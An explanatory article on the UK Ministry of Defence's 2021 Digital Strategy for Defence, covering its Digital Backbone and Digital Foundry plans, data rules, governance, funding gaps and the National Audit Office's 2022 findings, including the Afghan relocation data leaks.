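# The UK Ministry of Defence's Digital Strategy for Defence (2021)

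## Why the Ministry of Defence wrote the strategy and what it promised by 2025

The *Digital Strategy for Defence* is a policy paper on how the UK's Ministry of Defence and armed forces should use data and information technology. The Ministry published it on 27 May 2021, with outcomes due by 2025 and a looser vision for 2030. Its two main projects were the Digital Backbone and the Digital Foundry. The Backbone was to let data move securely across all of Defence, the Ministry's name for itself, the forces and their agencies. The Foundry, a software and data analytics centre, was to build tools on top of the Backbone.

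Defence Digital, an organisation of about 3,000 people that ran shared IT for the Ministry, led the work. It was part of Strategic Command, which holds capabilities shared by the Army, Navy and Air Force, such as special forces, medical services and satellite communications. Its head, Charles Forte, was also the Ministry's chief information officer (CIO), accountable for its use of technology and data. As CIO he led the digital function, which comprised digital staff across the whole Ministry. Most of them worked for other parts of Defence, chiefly the main budget-holding organisations, called Top-Level Budgets (TLBs), which include the Army, Navy and Air commands. In *The Digital Strategy for Defence* (2022), the National Audit Office, which independently audits government spending for Parliament, reported that the Ministry had more than 2,000 applications and systems with 200,000 users.

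### The policy line from 2020 to 2021

The case for the strategy started from military doctrine. In 2020 the Ministry published the Integrated Operating Concept, which dropped the idea of war and peace as two separate states and asked the forces to be active against rivals all the time, mostly below the threshold of open conflict. *Defence in a competitive age*, a Command Paper that ministers presented to Parliament in March 2021, listed what the concept required: integration across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace; integration with the rest of government; more engagement abroad; more assertiveness; and forces that are "information led". The digital programme grew out of the demand for information-led forces. A ship, an aircraft and a patrol on the ground can act as one force only if each can see what the others see. The Ministry calls acting together in this way, including with allies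 and other departments, multi-domain integration.

Political backing came in November 2020, when the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, told Parliament that new defence investment would go to "the technologies that will revolutionise warfare". Forte quoted the line in his foreword to the strategy and presented the Backbone as the way to meet Johnson's intent. Defence Digital's *Hello World from the Digital Foundry* (2021), a July blog post, also traced the growing interest in digital to Johnson's announcement. The strategy's preface quotes a scene Johnson described, in which sensors on satellites or drones spot a distant ambush and warn a soldier in hostile territory. Artificial intelligence (AI) then works out a range of responses, from an air strike to a drone swarm or a cyber attack. This requires data to move between the services' systems immediately, securely and in a form that software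 can read, which the Ministry could not count on in 2021.

In March 2021 the government responded to sharper competition between states by publishing the Integrated Review, its overall policy on security, defence, development and foreign affairs. The Command Paper, published the same month, set out the Ministry's share of the work and a budget of £188 billion over four years, an increase of £24 billion.

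The Command Paper devotes one full paragraph to digital matters, in which the Ministry of Defence gave Strategic Command the job of leading a digital transformation programme built around a "singular, modern and secure Digital Backbone". The ministry wanted to make significant savings by replacing old and unreliable infrastructure, and to join up its networks with those of other departments. It also wanted to exploit all its data through the cloud and across secure networks, so that commanders and officials could make faster and better decisions, including with NATO and key allies. Elsewhere in the paper, it promised to harden its systems against cyber attack, automate tasks so that it could run a leaner workforce, create a defence AI centre, and write an AI strategy and a "Digital People Strategy" that would put career management on personnel's phones and tablets.

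Most of this went into the strategy two months later. The Ministry described the Backbone with the same adjectives, placed the AI centre inside the Foundry, made cyber defence one of five objectives and forecast savings from automation and fewer data centres. It left the AI strategy and the career-management applications to other documents.

Multi-domain integration depends on linking sensors to weapons, which the Ministry of Defence promised to do. Yet it also wrote that the strategy "recognises the boundary with weapon systems and platforms", and with control systems and other technology outside ordinary IT. On a plain reading, the digital function would build a network for every sensor, but its plan would not cover the ships, aircraft and vehicles carrying the sensors. The Ministry acknowledged this difficulty by listing the interoperability of existing platforms and its limited influence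 over what industry and allies build among the constraints on delivery. The National Audit Office declined to draw the same boundary in its own review, arguing that modern warfare needs data and applications to move between office IT and deployed military technology.

### The diagnosis, and how old it was

The Ministry was blunt about its own condition. It named four faults:

- Its data sat in internal and contractual silos, where people found it hard to reach and combine.
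- Its core technology was "too fragmented, fragile, insecure and obsolescent".
- It had critical gaps in digital skills across the organisation.
- Its processes and culture still belonged to the industrial age.

The Digital Strategy for Defence traced these problems partly to an IT core that had grown piece by piece over many years. The Ministry had too often given up replacing old equipment in favour of other priorities, and had often sacrificed integration in the same way when it bought new systems. It had particular gaps in hyperscale cloud (the very large shared computing services that commercial providers run) at every level of security classification.

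The process for ordering a pair of boots shows three of the four faults, all but the skills gap. The National Audit Office mapped how the Ministry ordered basic goods for land forces and found 29 information systems and 23 people in the chain. Several of the systems only re-routed the order and converted it into a format the next system could read. Some of these belonged to the Ministry and some to Leidos, a contractor that manages its warehouses. Two of the Ministry's three main inventory systems dated from the 1980s.

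Very little of the diagnosis was new. According to the National Audit Office, the Ministry's Defence Information Vision of 2009 had identified inefficient processes, data that was insecure or hard to share, and systems that could not work together. The Ministry's 2011 digital strategy described information as a strategic asset and called for closer links with partners, and the Ministry repeated both points ten years later. (The auditors' footnote cites both documents under one title, *MOD Information Strategy 2011*, dated October 2009, so they may be less distinct than the text implies.) Another strategy, *Digital in defence* (December 2012), covered the department's part in the government's "Digital by Default" agenda.

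The 2021 strategy replaced two documents from 2019. The Digital and IT Functional Strategy, dated January, announced the Ministry's digital function, and Enabling Warfare in the Information Age, dated December, described how the Ministry was building up the function's capability. The January document was published online in April as the Ministry of Defence's *Digital and information technologies strategy* (2019), and the 2021 strategy has much in common with it. In the earlier strategy, the Ministry complained of "too many different, unconnected systems" that were expensive to maintain and often dependent on custom software. It wanted "a single integrated D&IT system" (D&IT being digital and information technologies), similar to what it later called the Backbone. Its guiding principles were cohesion, integration, and speed and adaptability; in 2021 it shortened the third to speed and added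 business rigour.

Even the vision is nearly the same as in 2019. The Ministry then wanted transformative capability, for "sustainable military and business advantage", that would be safe, joined up and simple to use, and that would reach "the front line" quickly and in quantity. In 2021 it kept all of that but changed "the front line" to "all in Defence" and added an opening statement about the value of data.

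Repetition since 2009 is harder to excuse than repetition since 2019, when the Ministry founded a function that could hardly have finished its work by 2021. The longer repetition suggests that the Ministry had long known what was wrong but struggled to act on it. The same holds for the rest of Whitehall, where the National Audit Office had counted 11 central government digital strategies over 25 years that failed to change a pattern of poor performance. The National Audit Office thought the Ministry's new attempt might go better mainly because the most senior defence officials strongly supported it.

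### Ends, ways and means

The Ministry arranged the strategy by a formula familiar to military planners: ends, ways and means, or what to achieve, how, and with what.

The strategy's ends begin with its vision for 2030. The Ministry of Defence wrote on the strategy's publication page that Defence would value data as a strategic asset, "the mineral ore that fuels integration", and use it to enable a "system-of-systems approach", in which separate systems work as parts of a larger one. The ministry's financial argument for this was that digital change would save money, time and staff, and that Defence could put the savings into data-driven military equipment.

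For 2025 the Ministry of Defence promised three outcomes, all in the present tense, as if describing a visit in that year:

- A secure, singular and modern Digital Backbone "is connecting sensors, effectors and deciders" across military and business activity and with partners. Effectors are whatever acts on a target, such as a missile or a cyber weapon; deciders are the people in between.
- A Digital Foundry is "unleashing the power of Defence's Data" and exploiting AI and other new technologies.
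- An "empowered, skilled and agile" digital function is driving multi-domain integration and the wider transformation of Defence.

Five objectives support the outcomes. The Ministry gave them no separate deadline, but in the PDF edition they appear on the same page as the heading "Where Digital will be by 2025". In *Digital Strategy for Defence*, a summary for its member technology companies, the trade body techUK treated the objectives as due by 2025, like the outcomes.

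The ways are the work on people, processes, data and technology to build the Backbone, and plans to secure it, exploit it and integrate it with partners. The means are four programmes to build early momentum (people and skills, a cloud platform, data, and cyber defence) and a planned extra £1.6 billion over ten years. Delivery also depended on parallel reforms to personnel, logistics support, acquisition and culture elsewhere in Defence.

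### Which promises could be measured

The strategy's objectives for 2025 vary a good deal in how easily anyone could tell whether the Ministry had met them.

| Objective | What the Ministry promised | What a reader could check |
|---|---|---|
| Data exploited at scale and speed | Data used as a strategic asset, together with new technologies | Very little: no volume, speed or list of uses |
| Right talent in a single unified function | Leading-edge skills, in partnership with industry and academia | Whether a single function exists, but no number of posts to fill |
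| Cyber defence reset | Systems secure by design and resilient to attack | Whether the work took place, but no level of risk that would count as acceptable |
| Modern technology platform | A single technology backbone | Whether one platform had replaced many, but no count of systems to retire |
| Step-change in digital delivery | Capability that works reliably, is cost-competitive and arrives on time | Punctuality, reliability and cost, but no starting figure or target |

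The three outcomes are no more precise. An auditor could check whether a Foundry and an AI centre existed, but there is no agreed test for "unleashing", "empowered" or "driving". The Ministry also did not specify how many sensors the Backbone had to connect, at which security classifications, or with which allies, so a Backbone linking only two headquarters would fit the wording as well as one linking the whole fleet.

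The strategy's detailed chapters contain commitments that are easier to check. The Ministry of Defence undertook to make hyperscale cloud available at several classification levels, to have a next-generation network in place, and to test all new technology investments for compliance with common standards. Each of these can be judged as met or not met, or nearly so, but none has its own date.

A strategy of this kind usually leaves numbers to a delivery plan, and the Digital Strategy for Defence does refer to one. But the Ministry admitted that it had "poor awareness" of what its IT infrastructure contained, and without a full list of its old systems it could not easily report what share it had replaced. In 2022 the National Audit Office found plans for individual programmes but no overall plan that would show progress across the strategy.

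### The refresh that was due within 18 months

The strategy's most exact deadline was for its own revision. In the 2021 edition, the Ministry deliberately concentrated on building the foundations and left a fuller treatment of exploitation, meaning the actual use of the data, to a successor. Forte, the Ministry's CIO, wrote in his foreword to the PDF edition that "we will iterate and refresh our strategy within 18 months". He said the new version would expand on how to build the Foundry, for which plans were "still in their infancy". The web edition mentions a successor but doesn't give the deadline, because it omits the foreword.

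The PDF's cover is dated April 2021, but the strategy was published on 27 May. The refresh was therefore due in October or November 2022, depending on which date is used.

The evidence indicates that the Ministry missed the date by years. The auditors' report of 19 October 2022 still dealt with the May 2021 text. In March 2025 the official publication page listed no updates since the day of publication. In December 2025 the web edition still carried no notice that it had been superseded, although the Ministry had added such a notice to the 2019 strategy.

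The Ministry of Defence published narrower documents that covered some of the missing ground. The *Data Strategy for Defence*, published in September 2021, included a strand on exploitation and set its own data outcomes for 2025. In it, the Ministry ranked data as an asset "second only to people". The *Cyber Resilience Strategy for Defence* followed in April 2022, and its signatories, including Forte, called cyber resilience fundamental to delivering the Backbone. The *Cloud Strategic Roadmap for Defence*, also with a foreword by Forte, covered cloud services. The Ministry had announced sub-strategies on all three subjects in 2021, separately from the refresh, so these documents do not fulfil Forte's promise.

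By the end of 2025, the Ministry was preparing a replacement. *UK MoD overhauling digital strategy amid concerns over 'exceptionally vulnerable' networks*, Rozouvan's article for the defence publisher Janes, reported from a London conference that December that the Ministry expected to publish a new Digital and Data Strategy for Defence before the third quarter of 2026. Brigadier Jamie Balfour, Defence Digital's head of digital strategy, told Janes that the 2021 data strategy still had "richness within details" but needed updating for new threats and technologies. Even on that timetable, the successor would be about three and a half years late. Forte retired in June 2026 after eight years in post, according to the Ministry of Defence's *NAD Group appoints new Chief Digital and Information Officer* (2026), where NAD stands for National Armaments Director.

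## How the Digital Backbone and Digital Foundry were meant to work

The National Audit Office's map of how land forces order boots shows 29 systems and 23 people. The process starts in a deployed unit's inventory system, which checks the entry, searches for local stock and forwards the order. Other systems validate the item's identifying number, match the order to a contract (old and new contracts have separate systems), allocate stock, send picking instructions to the warehouse, print a packing label and tidy up the delivery address. Some systems only pass the order along, and one of these appears on the map four times. The map is simplified and leaves out munitions and anything for deployed ships and aircraft.

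The Ministry of Defence's strategy described a future in which nobody would place such an order. "Intelligent pallets" would detect what a unit had used, and the Backbone would pass the reading to joined-up inventory and transport services, which would send replacements automatically. The Ministry did not explain how it would get from the 29 systems to the pallets. But the comparison makes it fairly clear that the Backbone was meant to remove most of the translation between systems, through common formats and shared access to the data.

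### From sonar to decision

The Ministry of Defence listed the Backbone's technical parts as networks, gateways, hosting, middleware and user interfaces, including identity and access controls. It did not trace a path through them. Its example from mine clearance, however, gives enough detail to reconstruct one:

1. An autonomous vehicle surveys the seabed with sonar and records large volumes of detailed data. The sonar is the sensor.
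2. A network carries the data back to the UK at the Secret classification. Where it meets a network with a different level of security, a gateway controls what may cross.
3. Hosting services, in a cloud or a data centre, store the data.
4. Middleware, which is software that lets separate applications exchange data, passes it to analysis tools. One planned use was change detection, or comparing a new survey with an old one to find objects that were not there before.
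5. Identity controls establish who is asking for the results and whether that person may see them.
6. A mission planner, the decision-maker, reviews the analysis and approves digital orders for the next mission from any location.
7. The orders go to the effector, in this case the vehicle that clears the mines.

The Ministry's own account covers the survey, transfer, storage, analysis and digital orders. It does not mention an effector, and nothing in it has to happen within seconds. A sonar survey can wait until a ship has a good connection, so this is a much easier case than Johnson's soldier, for whom a late warning of an ambush is useless.

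In the *Data Strategy for Defence*, the Ministry of Defence applied the same chain to cases where the effector is not a weapon. In one, it is a software patch for a cyber threat. In another, a soldier's radio batteries signal that they are running low, which prompts a drone to deliver new ones. Software approves the delivery, and the commander steps in only if circumstances demand it, for example when stocks are short.

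### The parts of the Backbone

The plan was built on cloud hosting because applications on a common platform can share data more easily and grow without new hardware. The Ministry of Defence wanted soldiers to process data in the cloud on the battlefield and officials to run finance software on the move. It also wanted hyperscale cloud at several security classifications, because a service that handled only the least sensitive data would be of little use in a war.

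At Official, the lowest classification, this mostly meant moving existing work. By February 2023, when it published the *Cloud Strategic Roadmap for Defence*, the Ministry of Defence had put more than 400 Official workloads on public cloud services, using several suppliers to avoid depending on one. Providing a cloud for Secret work was harder. The ministry's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) set a date of the end of 2022 for a Secret cloud and 2024 for one above Secret. Eight months later, the roadmap scheduled the first working version of a Secret hyperscale service for the first half of 2024 and the full version for the second half. If both documents refer to the same service, the date had slipped by at least a year.

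The "next generation network" consisted of several programmes. The National Audit Office described one that would supply the core network and its gateways, another that would replace military communications satellites, and a third that would give land forces new tactical communications. The Backbone needed all of them, since a message from a patrol might cross a radio link, a satellite and the core network before reaching a headquarters.

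User services are the part that staff see, such as devices, software and technical support, at bases and on deployment. The Ministry of Defence wanted to provide them "within a single synthetic environment", but did not explain the phrase.

Under the heading "Single IT Road System", the Ministry proposed to manage its IT infrastructure as one entity with common standards, even though many organisations ran parts of it. The "rules of the road" would cover routine work such as patching software, recording how systems are set up, approving changes and handling faults. The Ministry wanted data to travel safely across the infrastructure regardless of who ran each part, just as drivers can use a road safely without knowing who owns it.

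The Ministry of Defence needed rules for designing systems as well as running them, so it added a Common Technology Architecture, which it outlined in the data strategy. This is a catalogue with three levels: broad categories such as data, types of service within them such as data management, and individual services that projects can use as building blocks. A project that followed the catalogue could connect to the Backbone without inventing its own interface. This was probably the most important part of the design, because standards could apply to systems that Defence Digital neither owned nor ran.

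The Joint Crypt-Key Programme, the Defensive Cyber Operations Programme and the Cyber Resilience Programme were to secure the Backbone. The first would modernise the cryptography that protects secret communications. Judging by their names, the second would probably respond to attacks and the third would remove weaknesses beforehand, but the Ministry of Defence did not say which programme would handle which security tasks. The tasks it listed included changing staff behaviour, checking suppliers and fixing known vulnerabilities.

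The *Cyber Resilience Strategy for Defence* (2022) described some of the technical design. The Ministry of Defence chose a "zero-trust" architecture, in which systems check each request for access instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network, and planned a central service to manage identities. The Backbone was supposed to be secure by 2025, but the 2022 strategy set later dates for Defence's critical functions, which were to be much harder to attack by 2026, and for all Defence organisations, which were to withstand known methods of attack by 2030.

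### Six rules for data

A fast network doesn't help if people can't find or read the data on it. When the Ministry of Defence reviewed 100 of its systems, only 25% had data that software could discover with minimal manual help. As examples of the consequences, the data strategy describes an intelligence analyst who scrolled by hand through 500 gigabytes of captured enemy material in a spreadsheet, and a pilot who used another spreadsheet to calculate where to drop high-altitude parachutists.

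The Ministry's remedy was six data rules, which it stated briefly in May 2021 and made mandatory four months later.

| Rule | Digital Strategy, May 2021 | Added by the Data Strategy, September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | Know what data Defence has and where it is; stop hiding it in silos | Keep control even when a supplier holds the data; never outsource accountability for it |
| Enduring | Maintain data beyond the project that produced it | Show how the data will outlive the programme, and pay for its upkeep |
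| Curated | Manage data consistently throughout its life | Keep data separate from platforms; appoint owners and stewards; list it in a shared catalogue |
| Standardised | Follow industry, government, management and technical standards | Identify the master copy; reuse existing data before creating more |
| Exploitable | Put data close to the people who use it | Replace "need to know" with "need to share"; provide machine-readable access |
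| Secure and digital by design | Keep data trusted, secure and lawful; plan for it from the start | Protect data at every stage; know where it goes; limit access to the right people |

Sovereignty had the widest commercial effect. Suppliers held a large amount of Defence data, which the Ministry found difficult to access or could not update without paying. The boots map shows how this happens, since part of the order passes through Leidos's systems. New contracts would therefore have to state what data the supplier must hand over and in what form.

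Making data easier to exploit makes it harder to secure. The Ministry wanted staff to share data by default, but it also wanted "the right people" to see "the right data and no more". Doing both requires making data easy to find and then checking each person who asks for it, which depends heavily on the identity service. Without a reliable one, the safest choice for anyone in charge of sensitive data is to keep it in a silo.

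Enforcement was rather tentative. The Ministry of Defence said all programmes would have to demonstrate compliance, and warned that failure "could be a blocker" to approval. Programmes and TLBs had to pay for the work from their own budgets. The targets in the data strategy, such as 80% of Defence organisations adopting the common data technologies, were only examples "to be fully defined".

Project Kraken provided some evidence that the effort would be worthwhile. The Royal Navy built this data platform with industry to combine personnel, engineering and supply data from many systems. By the Ministry's figures, it cut the time needed to forecast the cost of stores contracts from six weeks to 20 minutes. Workforce planners could test their assumptions in about two and a half hours, down from around ten weeks. But Kraken served only the Navy, which could set its own priorities, while the Backbone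 had to achieve the same across all the services.

### The Foundry and its AI centre

The Ministry of Defence planned to form the Foundry from existing centres of expertise in data, automation and AI, together with new teams and partners in industry, universities and the rest of government. It called the Foundry a "federated ecosystem", meaning a group of teams in different organisations, led by Defence Digital.

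The Foundry's teams were to work in short cycles, according to the government's standard for digital services, and deliver tools to users in near real time. The Ministry of Defence added in its data strategy that the Foundry would take in and catalogue new data, test emerging technologies and make its algorithms available for others to reuse. The Ministry also expected to save money by requiring staff to use common tools instead of developing local ones.

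The Foundry depended on the Backbone for nearly everything, from readable data to a cloud to run its software. The Ministry still chose a "twin track", building both at once while the existing centres did most of the exploitation work in the meantime. A good argument for this is that commands are more likely to clean up their data if they can already see a tool that needs it. The risk is that teams build early tools around whatever data and hosting are available, and so add to the systems that someone must later replace. The Ministry had also not fully funded the Foundry when it published the strategy.

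The Ministry of Defence gave its fullest account of the Defence AI Centre in the AI strategy. The centre drew its experts from Defence Digital, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (the Ministry's research agency) and the part of its equipment-buying organisation that works on future capabilities. It reached initial operating capability, the point at which it could begin work, in April 2022. It had three jobs:

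- to promote the development and use of AI across Defence;
- to coordinate AI projects and help successful ones grow;
- to provide common services, data sources and expertise to other teams.

According to the same document, there is "no single overall owner for AI in Defence". TLBs and equipment programmes would be responsible for most of the delivery, and a separate AI and Autonomy Unit would oversee policy on matters such as ethics and acceptable risk. The centre would influence everyone else mainly through technical standards, a practitioner's handbook and the services it offered.

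### The Afghan casework platform

The National Audit Office gave one example of the Foundry at work. In April 2021 the Ministry and the Home Office launched the Afghan Relocations and Assistance Policy (ARAP), a scheme for Afghans who had worked for the UK in Afghanistan. At first the ARAP team relied on email to share data. On 20 September, weeks after the Taliban took control of the country, the Ministry sent an email to a list of Afghans eligible for evacuation with their addresses in the "To" field, where every recipient could see them. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2023), fined the Ministry £350,000 and counted 265 people in that month's email breaches. A later ministerial statement, *Update on Ex-Gratia Scheme Following 2021 Data Incident* (Pollard, 2025), gave the number as 277.

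The Foundry's automation team and the Chief Data Office, also part of Defence Digital, then built a secure casework platform in six weeks, using common architectures and systems. It gave caseworkers a dashboard and better analysis tools. The Ministry told the National Audit Office that caseworkers could now track and assist more than 10,000 people. This example supports the design better than any of the futuristic scenarios do, because the team worked quickly with existing parts. But it was a single urgent project for one team, and the Ministry itself reported its success.

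A separate and much larger leak took place in February 2022. In July 2025, the Ministry of Defence disclosed to Parliament that an official had emailed an ARAP casework file outside authorised government systems, believing it held 150 names. The file was a spreadsheet with details relating to 18,700 applicants, according to UK Parliament's *Data security across government*. Hasrat (2026), in *UK defence committee blames MoD for leak of 25,000 Afghans' data*, put the number at about 25,000 and reported that the House of Commons Defence Committee had called the leak a "systemic and foreseeable failure".

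The official accounts indicate only that, five months after the first breach, someone could still email a casework file out of the Ministry's systems without knowing what it contained. The auditors gave no completion date for the Foundry's platform, so it is unclear whether caseworkers had it by then, or whether it ever held the data in question.

The Ministry has since described tighter controls in a casework system called DACS. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary of the Ministry of Defence* (2025) quotes David Williams, the permanent secretary, as saying that the system has stricter access controls, keeps logs for auditors and prevents users from sharing data outside secure systems unless they follow the proper procedures. The auditors did not name the Foundry's platform, so it is unclear whether DACS is the same system.

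### How singular the Backbone could be

The Ministry of Defence called the Backbone "singular", meaning that it would have common standards and architecture, a cohesive workforce and direction from the CIO. It would not be a single network, which security alone would have ruled out.

Defence handles data classified as Official, Secret or Above Secret. The National Audit Office found that each level sometimes needs its own system, and that the extra security approvals at the higher levels can cause delays. For example, Secret sonar data cannot simply be sent to a contractor who works on an Official network. The Ministry of Defence admitted in its AI strategy that it needed effective ways to move data between classifications, and said that diodes, which let data through in only one direction, would have to become commonplace.

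Alliances divide the data further. According to the Ministry of Defence's cloud roadmap, its Permanent Joint Headquarters then had 25 named operations, each in its own data domain. An operation shared with Kenya might run alongside support for a European Union mission in Somalia, with no exchange of data between them. Better technology would not remove that division, because the operations involve different partners.

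The National Audit Office pointed out that the Royal Navy has limited time to work on ships' digital systems in port, and that ships often have weak connections at sea. A ship may have to store a large sonar file until it has a better connection, or analyse the file on board and send home only the result. The Ministry of Defence included this second approach in its cloud plans as edge computing, which means processing data close to where a force collects it. One of the roadmap's imagined users is a submariner who analyses local data while submerged. This approach is sensible, but a submarine that is out of contact works from its own copy of the data, which becomes older until the submarine can reconnect.

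The most serious limit is the boundary with weapon systems and platforms. In May 2021 the Ministry of Defence spoke of "connecting any sensor to any effector via any decision-maker". Its data strategy that September promised to connect "the right sensors, effectors and decision-makers". The ministry gave no reason for the change, but the later version is easier to believe.

Under the data strategy, heads of equipment programmes were to treat data separately from the platform and write mandatory requirements for it, and those responsible for military capabilities were to make sure that data could flow out of platforms. This could work well for an aircraft that is still being designed, but it does much less for a warship already in service, whose systems were not designed to share data in this way.

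The 2022 cyber strategy kept the same division. The Ministry classed the Backbone as part of the "digital enterprise" and platforms with built-in digital equipment as "Defence capabilities". Sponsors and programme heads had to pay to protect their own capabilities. A ship's sensors would therefore join the Backbone only if the people responsible for the ship paid to connect and secure them.

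## Who had to deliver the strategy, and what auditors found in 2022

Most of the people who would have to connect ships, aircraft and vehicles to the Backbone did not work for Forte, the CIO. He directly controlled only about three-fifths of the Ministry's digital spending.

### What the CIO could order

The Ministry of Defence listed the CIO's powers in the second part of the strategy. He could:

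- set digital policy and standards for all of Defence and make sure that people followed them, including in every new system;
- check that each TLB's digital plans fitted the strategy;
- help to define senior digital jobs, and take part in choosing and approving the people who filled them;
- hold senior digital leaders to account for their yearly objectives;
- bring every digital project in Defence into one set of records.

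The list does not include control of other organisations' digital budgets, although the CIO sat on the committee that approves the Ministry's major investments.

He answered to the head of Strategic Command for Defence Digital. For the wider digital function, he answered to the permanent secretary, the Ministry's most senior civil servant, and to a steering committee that set the function's direction. The committee included the permanent secretary, the vice-chief of the defence staff, the head of Strategic Command and the Ministry's non-executive directors.

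The TLBs and some other parts of Defence had their own CIOs, 16 in all. Each had to write a three-year digital plan for their organisation and represent it within the function. According to the National Audit Office, Forte set half of their appraisal objectives. But they also had to meet their own organisation's priorities, and some told the auditors that they lacked authority over digital work even inside their own TLB.

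The Ministry estimated that it would spend £4.4 billion on digital in 2021-22, £2.7 billion of it through Defence Digital and £1.7 billion through the TLBs. Forte did not fully control the £2.7 billion. Defence Digital committed most of its spending to programmes in the Equipment Plan, the Ministry's ten-year budget for buying and supporting equipment, and Strategic Command managed that money separately from the rest of Defence Digital's budget. Forte had to work with Strategic Command to move resources around his own organisation.

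Officials did not think he needed the whole budget. In November 2022, Williams argued to the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine departments' value for money, that the Ministry could get the same effect if it could see all the spending, had a network of CIOs and set common standards (*Oral evidence*, 2022). This is a reasonable way to run a department where the Navy has to decide what goes on a ship. But the Ministry could not yet see all the spending, though Laurence Lee, the second permanent secretary and its senior champion for digital, told the same hearing that it was "close". The Ministry's four most senior officials had commissioned an independent review of how it governed change in February 2022, and concluded that influence through the digital function was not enough.

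### Thirty-two tasks each

Forte's most direct tool was a yearly list of tasks. For 2022-23, nine TLBs each had to report on the same 32 tasks, making 288 reports in total. Of the 32, twelve concerned cyber defence, nine covered suppliers, delivery and processes, four concerned data, four technology and three workforce. Some tasks were preparatory, such as agreeing a plan for looking after data or taking part in a cyber audit. Others required the TLB to change how it worked, such as by routinely using the Foundry's services or checking that projects followed the data rules.

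At the end of June 2022, the TLBs reported that 66% of the tasks were on track or had only minor issues, and that another 29% had moderate issues or were at risk of not being completed. The TLBs assessed themselves, and the total gives agreeing a plan the same weight as changing a habit, so the 66% measures their cooperation more than how far they had integrated their systems.

For 2021-22, the digital function claimed "substantial assurance", meaning that its controls worked effectively with only minor weaknesses, and the Ministry's directorate of assurance supported the claim. But in early 2022 internal reviewers found that some technology teams, even within Defence Digital, had not adopted the common standards, because they were under pressure to deliver or wanted to innovate. Several groups in Defence were also designing technical architectures that did not conform to the common one.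 In March, internal auditors reported that the Ministry had no central strategy for its legacy systems (older systems still in use that newer technology has overtaken or that no longer meet the need) and had not fully mapped them.

TLB CIOs told the National Audit Office that Defence Digital's history of poor project delivery had undermined their trust and given them a reason to keep or build separate systems. This is probably the most damaging finding about the operating model, because a CIO who can't compel the TLBs has to offer shared services that they would choose anyway, and late projects make them less likely to do so.

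### How the Ministry paid for it

When the Ministry published the strategy, it had not secured all of the extra £1.6 billion it planned to invest. The National Audit Office reported that after the Integrated Review the Ministry asked for £1,125 million for digital transformation and £480 million for cyber defence. These requests total £1,605 million, so they are very probably the source of the £1.6 billion, although neither document makes the connection.

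| Item | What the Ministry wanted | What it had at first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital transformation over ten years | £1,125 million | £1,040 million | £85 million |
| Digital transformation in the first four years | £658 million | £410 million | £248 million |
| Cyber defence over ten years | £480 million | £480 million | None |
| Digital Foundry | £260 million on top of existing funds | Enough for centres of excellence only | £260 million |

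The first row includes the second. Over the full decade the Treasury gave the Ministry nearly all the money it had asked for, but too little of it came early, and money in the late 2020s was of limited use to a strategy with a 2025 deadline. If the £410 million is part of the £1,040 million, the Ministry had £163 million more for the last six years than it had planned to spend.

In March 2021 Defence Digital looked at ways to live within these limits, including delays to some Secret systems and to its plan to close data centres. Senior leaders thought the damage would be too great and asked for another way to fund everything. The answer came in the annual budget that the Ministry completed in March 2022, ten months after it published the strategy. Defence Digital balanced its whole ten-year budget, which covers much more than the strategy, with four measures:

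- It reviewed its project forecasts and lowered them by £190 million.
- It promised another £160 million of efficiencies.
- It moved £110 million from day-to-day spending to capital.
- It stopped £60 million of lower-priority work.

The Ministry also found the £260 million for the Foundry and now considered the strategy fully funded at £1,840 million. Of this, £480 million was for cyber defence and the rest was for digital transformation, including the Foundry.

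The four measures produced £520 million, but only the last £60 million came from giving something up. About two-thirds came from predictions that projects would cost less or that Defence Digital would save more. The National Audit Office had already warned, in its work on the Equipment Plan, that such assumptions can build up financial pressure in later years.

### Forecasts that could reopen the gap

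In October 2022 the Ministry's own Cost Assurance and Analysis Service forecast that Defence Digital's Equipment Plan programmes would realistically cost £1.4 billion, or 5%, more over ten years than project teams had estimated. Its credible worst case was £3.7 billion more, or 13%. Not all of these programmes belonged to the strategy, but the £1.4 billion is more than seven times what Defence Digital had just taken out of its forecasts, and nearly as large as the strategy's original £1.6 billion.

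The savings were uncertain too. Defence Digital had a formal target of £1,370 million in cash savings between 2023-24 and 2032-33, and an ambition of £2 billion. In June 2022, after adjusting for risk, it expected £1,215 million:

- £695 million from suppliers, for example by buying software licences once for the whole Ministry;
- £326 million from its workforce, partly by replacing contractors with cheaper civil servants;
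- £183 million from automating manual processes;
- £11 million from closing data centres.

The Ministry had named all four sources in the strategy, but data centres accounted for less than 1% of the total. The automation figure was a ten-year estimate based on a few examples. It depended on TLBs turning 30% of the time they saved into cash by cutting jobs, and nobody had yet decided which jobs to cut. When MPs asked whether the supplier savings were realistic, Williams, Lee and Forte all said yes. Forte added that Defence Digital was already getting economies of scale from buying IT centrally.

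Defence Digital expected to save £183 million in 2023-24, well above that year's target, but only £88 million in 2025-26, against a target of £137 million. Its forecast stayed below target in every later year. The strategy did not depend directly on these savings, because the Ministry could move money from elsewhere. But the rest of the Ministry's budget was also under pressure as inflation rose, and a new need for data skills had emerged just after the 2022 budget closed.

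All this was for new work. Updating or replacing old systems would cost far more. In 2019 Defence Digital estimated that it would spend £11.7 billion on this over a decade, which was 47% of its planned digital spending. The estimate didn't cover all of the Ministry's legacy systems.

### How the auditors worked

The National Audit Office examined whether the Ministry was on track to get value for money from the strategy. It collected evidence from November 2021 to August 2022 and generally used performance figures up to 30 June 2022. Between April and June it interviewed all 16 CIOs online using a common list of questions, then sorted the answers by theme to see where they agreed. It also spoke to officials such as Forte and the second permanent secretary, and to other people it chose with the Ministry's help. It reviewed business cases, board minutes, risk assessments, performance dashboards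 and internal correspondence, some dating back to 2015.

Interviewing every CIO was a strength, because the team heard from Defence Digital's customers as well as its managers. However, most of the numbers came from the Ministry, and the listed methods include no technical tests of any system.

The auditors' cut-off fell thirteen months after the strategy was published and three months after the budget that funded the Foundry, which had only recently set up its core team. By then auditors could judge whether the Ministry had organised, staffed and paid for the work, but not whether data would move between the services by 2025 or whether better performance in a single year would last.

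### Too few specialists

Williams told the Public Accounts Committee that access to skills was more likely than money to limit the pace of delivery. The auditors' evidence supports him. Defence Digital wanted to recruit 151 people with critical technical skills. By June 2022 it had hired 42, or 28%, and was bringing in another 39.

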